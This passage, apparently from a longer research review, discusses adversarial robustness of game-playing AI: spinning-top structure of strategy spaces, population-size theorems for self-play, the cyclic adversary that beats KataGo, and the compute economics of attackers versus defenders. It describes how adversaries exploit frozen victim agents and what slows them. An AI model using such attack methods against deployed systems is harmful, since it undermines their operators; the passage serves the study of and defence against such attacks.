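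As part of their evidence, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that very long cycles exist. In their proof, two Go players use the opening to identify themselves. Each fills a separate 180-point half of the board, and the order of the moves encodes a number. The players then look up both numbers in a shared table that lists the winner, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The same method gives a cycle of 47 strategies in noughts and crosses. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would play this way, and the proof does not show that the cycles become shorter among strong players.

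The researchers ran experiments on eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on three-by-three and four-by-four boards. For each game, they built 2,000 agents from standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, including some agents that tried to lose. About 1,000 agents per game remained after they removed duplicates. They then found an equilibrium mixture over all the agents, put the agents in that mixture into a first group, removed them, and repeated the process until none were left. The first and last groups were small, and the ones in the middle were the largest.

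A ninth data set, the 900 agents in AlphaStar's league, had a similar shape. But each agent had trained to beat its predecessors, so the shape may reflect AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft II. Colonel Blotto did not fit the pattern, because its groups kept growing as play improved. Kuhn poker resembled Blotto, so the account may not apply to games in which good players have to randomise.

The search agents also differed mainly in how far they looked ahead. None had trained to exploit a particular opponent, so the sample was unlikely to include anything like the cyclic adversary.

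### How large a population guarantees progress

A simplified game whose strategies form layers helps explain the claim about population size. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose a developer keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces the oldest with a new one that beats all of them.

A new strategy has to beat every member of the population, including the strongest, so it must come from the strongest member's layer or a higher one. It must also be new to the population, since no strategy beats itself. So if the population is at least as large as the layer, the layer eventually runs out of strategies that beat every member, and the next one has to come from a higher layer. With a population of one, training could cycle through a layer of rock, paper and scissors forever. A population that holds both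 rock and paper can only move up, because scissors loses to rock. The theorem guarantees progress for a population as large as the widest layer or, once training has passed that layer, as large as the highest layer reached so far. A smaller population may be enough, as two is for rock, paper and scissors.

The theorem as stated allows the developer to replace any member, which is too permissive. A developer who always replaced the newest member could cycle through rock, paper and scissors indefinitely while older members from weaker layers were never replaced. The experiments replaced the oldest member.

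A related theorem holds even without neat layers. If the population contains every strategy in one of the groups described above, any strategy that beats the whole population must belong to a stronger group.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on their sampled agents. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest sampled agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies, but above a critical size almost all runs reached the strongest agents. In the disc game, no population was large enough to avoid cycling.

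Developers can't use the theorem to calculate how many opponents they need, because measuring the widest layer requires searching the whole game tree. The theorem does suggest that an agent needs fewer opponents if it starts out skilled. An agent that begins by imitating experts, as AlphaStar did, would start above the widest part of the top.

### The cycle in Go

Wang and colleagues point out that their results conflict with this view. If Go becomes more transitive as skill increases, the stronger player should usually win in matches involving a program as strong as KataGo. But amateurs beat the cyclic adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs.

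These three players (a novice, a superhuman program and an adversary that ranks as a beginner) form a game of rock-paper-scissors, and the equilibrium uses each about a third of the time. The grouping method would therefore put them all in the same group, which shows how serious the conflict is.

In the layered version, a cycle has to fit inside one layer, so KataGo and the adversary share a layer. Every player who loses to KataGo but beats the adversary must also be in that layer, because losing to KataGo rules out a higher layer and beating the adversary rules out a lower one. These players range from novices to professionals, and a population as large as their layer would be impractical.

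The spinning top could still describe Go as a whole. A player with KataGo's general skill and an amateur's ability to deal with rings would beat all three, and the narrow tip may consist of such players. But a superhuman program is not necessarily near that tip. Strength relative to humans is a poor measure of height on the top, so a developer cannot use it to decide that a small population is enough.

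### Does the attacker have the advantage?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the attacker appears to have the advantage in Go. The defender has to deal with every serious weakness, while the attacker needs to find only one. A developer with a 99% chance of fixing each of 100 weaknesses, independently of the others, has only a 37% chance of fixing them all.

The attacker also has an easier learning problem because the victim is frozen, so the adversary can adapt to it for as long as necessary. An attacker with a copy of the victim can lose millions of training games with no penalty beyond the compute they use. Attackers can also share trained adversaries, which reduces the compute needed for the next attack, as it did against the May 2024 network.

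Defenders have some advantages of their own. Learning to stop a known attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds in Go, it took about one eighteenth of the compute used to find the attacks. Developers can also read their own agent's activations, and in simulated football, an adversary with access to them needed a tenth as much training.

Limiting access to the agent would slow down attackers who can neither download it nor train against a substitute. The average attack on a self-play agent in Laser Tag needed up to 15 million timesteps. If a service allowed one timestep per second, that would take almost six months.

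Tseng and colleagues hope for ways to generate attacks with less compute, which would also help defenders. If finding an attack in Go took a tenth of the compute, an average round would fall from about 600 GPU-days to 88, so the same total compute would cover almost seven times as many rounds. But attackers could use the improved method too, so it would favour the defender in the long run only if the victim has a limited number of weaknesses, or if training against many attacks also helps it resist the rest.

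### How the costs scale

Giving the victim more search is another way to use compute for defence. In Tseng and colleagues' experiments, quadrupling v9's search roughly quadrupled the compute the atari adversary needed, mainly because each training game took more compute to play. The defender also uses four times as much compute on every move of every game. Extra search helped the hardened networks less against the strongest adversaries than against copies of themselves with a fixed amount of search.

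The compute an attack needs is hard to extrapolate because adversaries improve unevenly. The large-ring adversary did better against KataGo's December 2023 network than the cyclic adversary trained to beat that network, even though the cyclic adversary had used almost four times as much additional compute. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cyclic adversary happened to learn a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

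The 2026 experiments with Global PSRO used a smaller game, 13-card Goofspiel. Increasing the number of game steps eightfold cut ordinary PSRO's estimated exploitability by a factor of 3, roughly the square root of the increase in compute. The same increase cut Global PSRO's estimated exploitability by a factor of 6.6, but most of that gain came early, and the final doubling of compute lowered it by only 18%. These estimates came from a learned attacker, so the true exploitability may have fallen more slowly.
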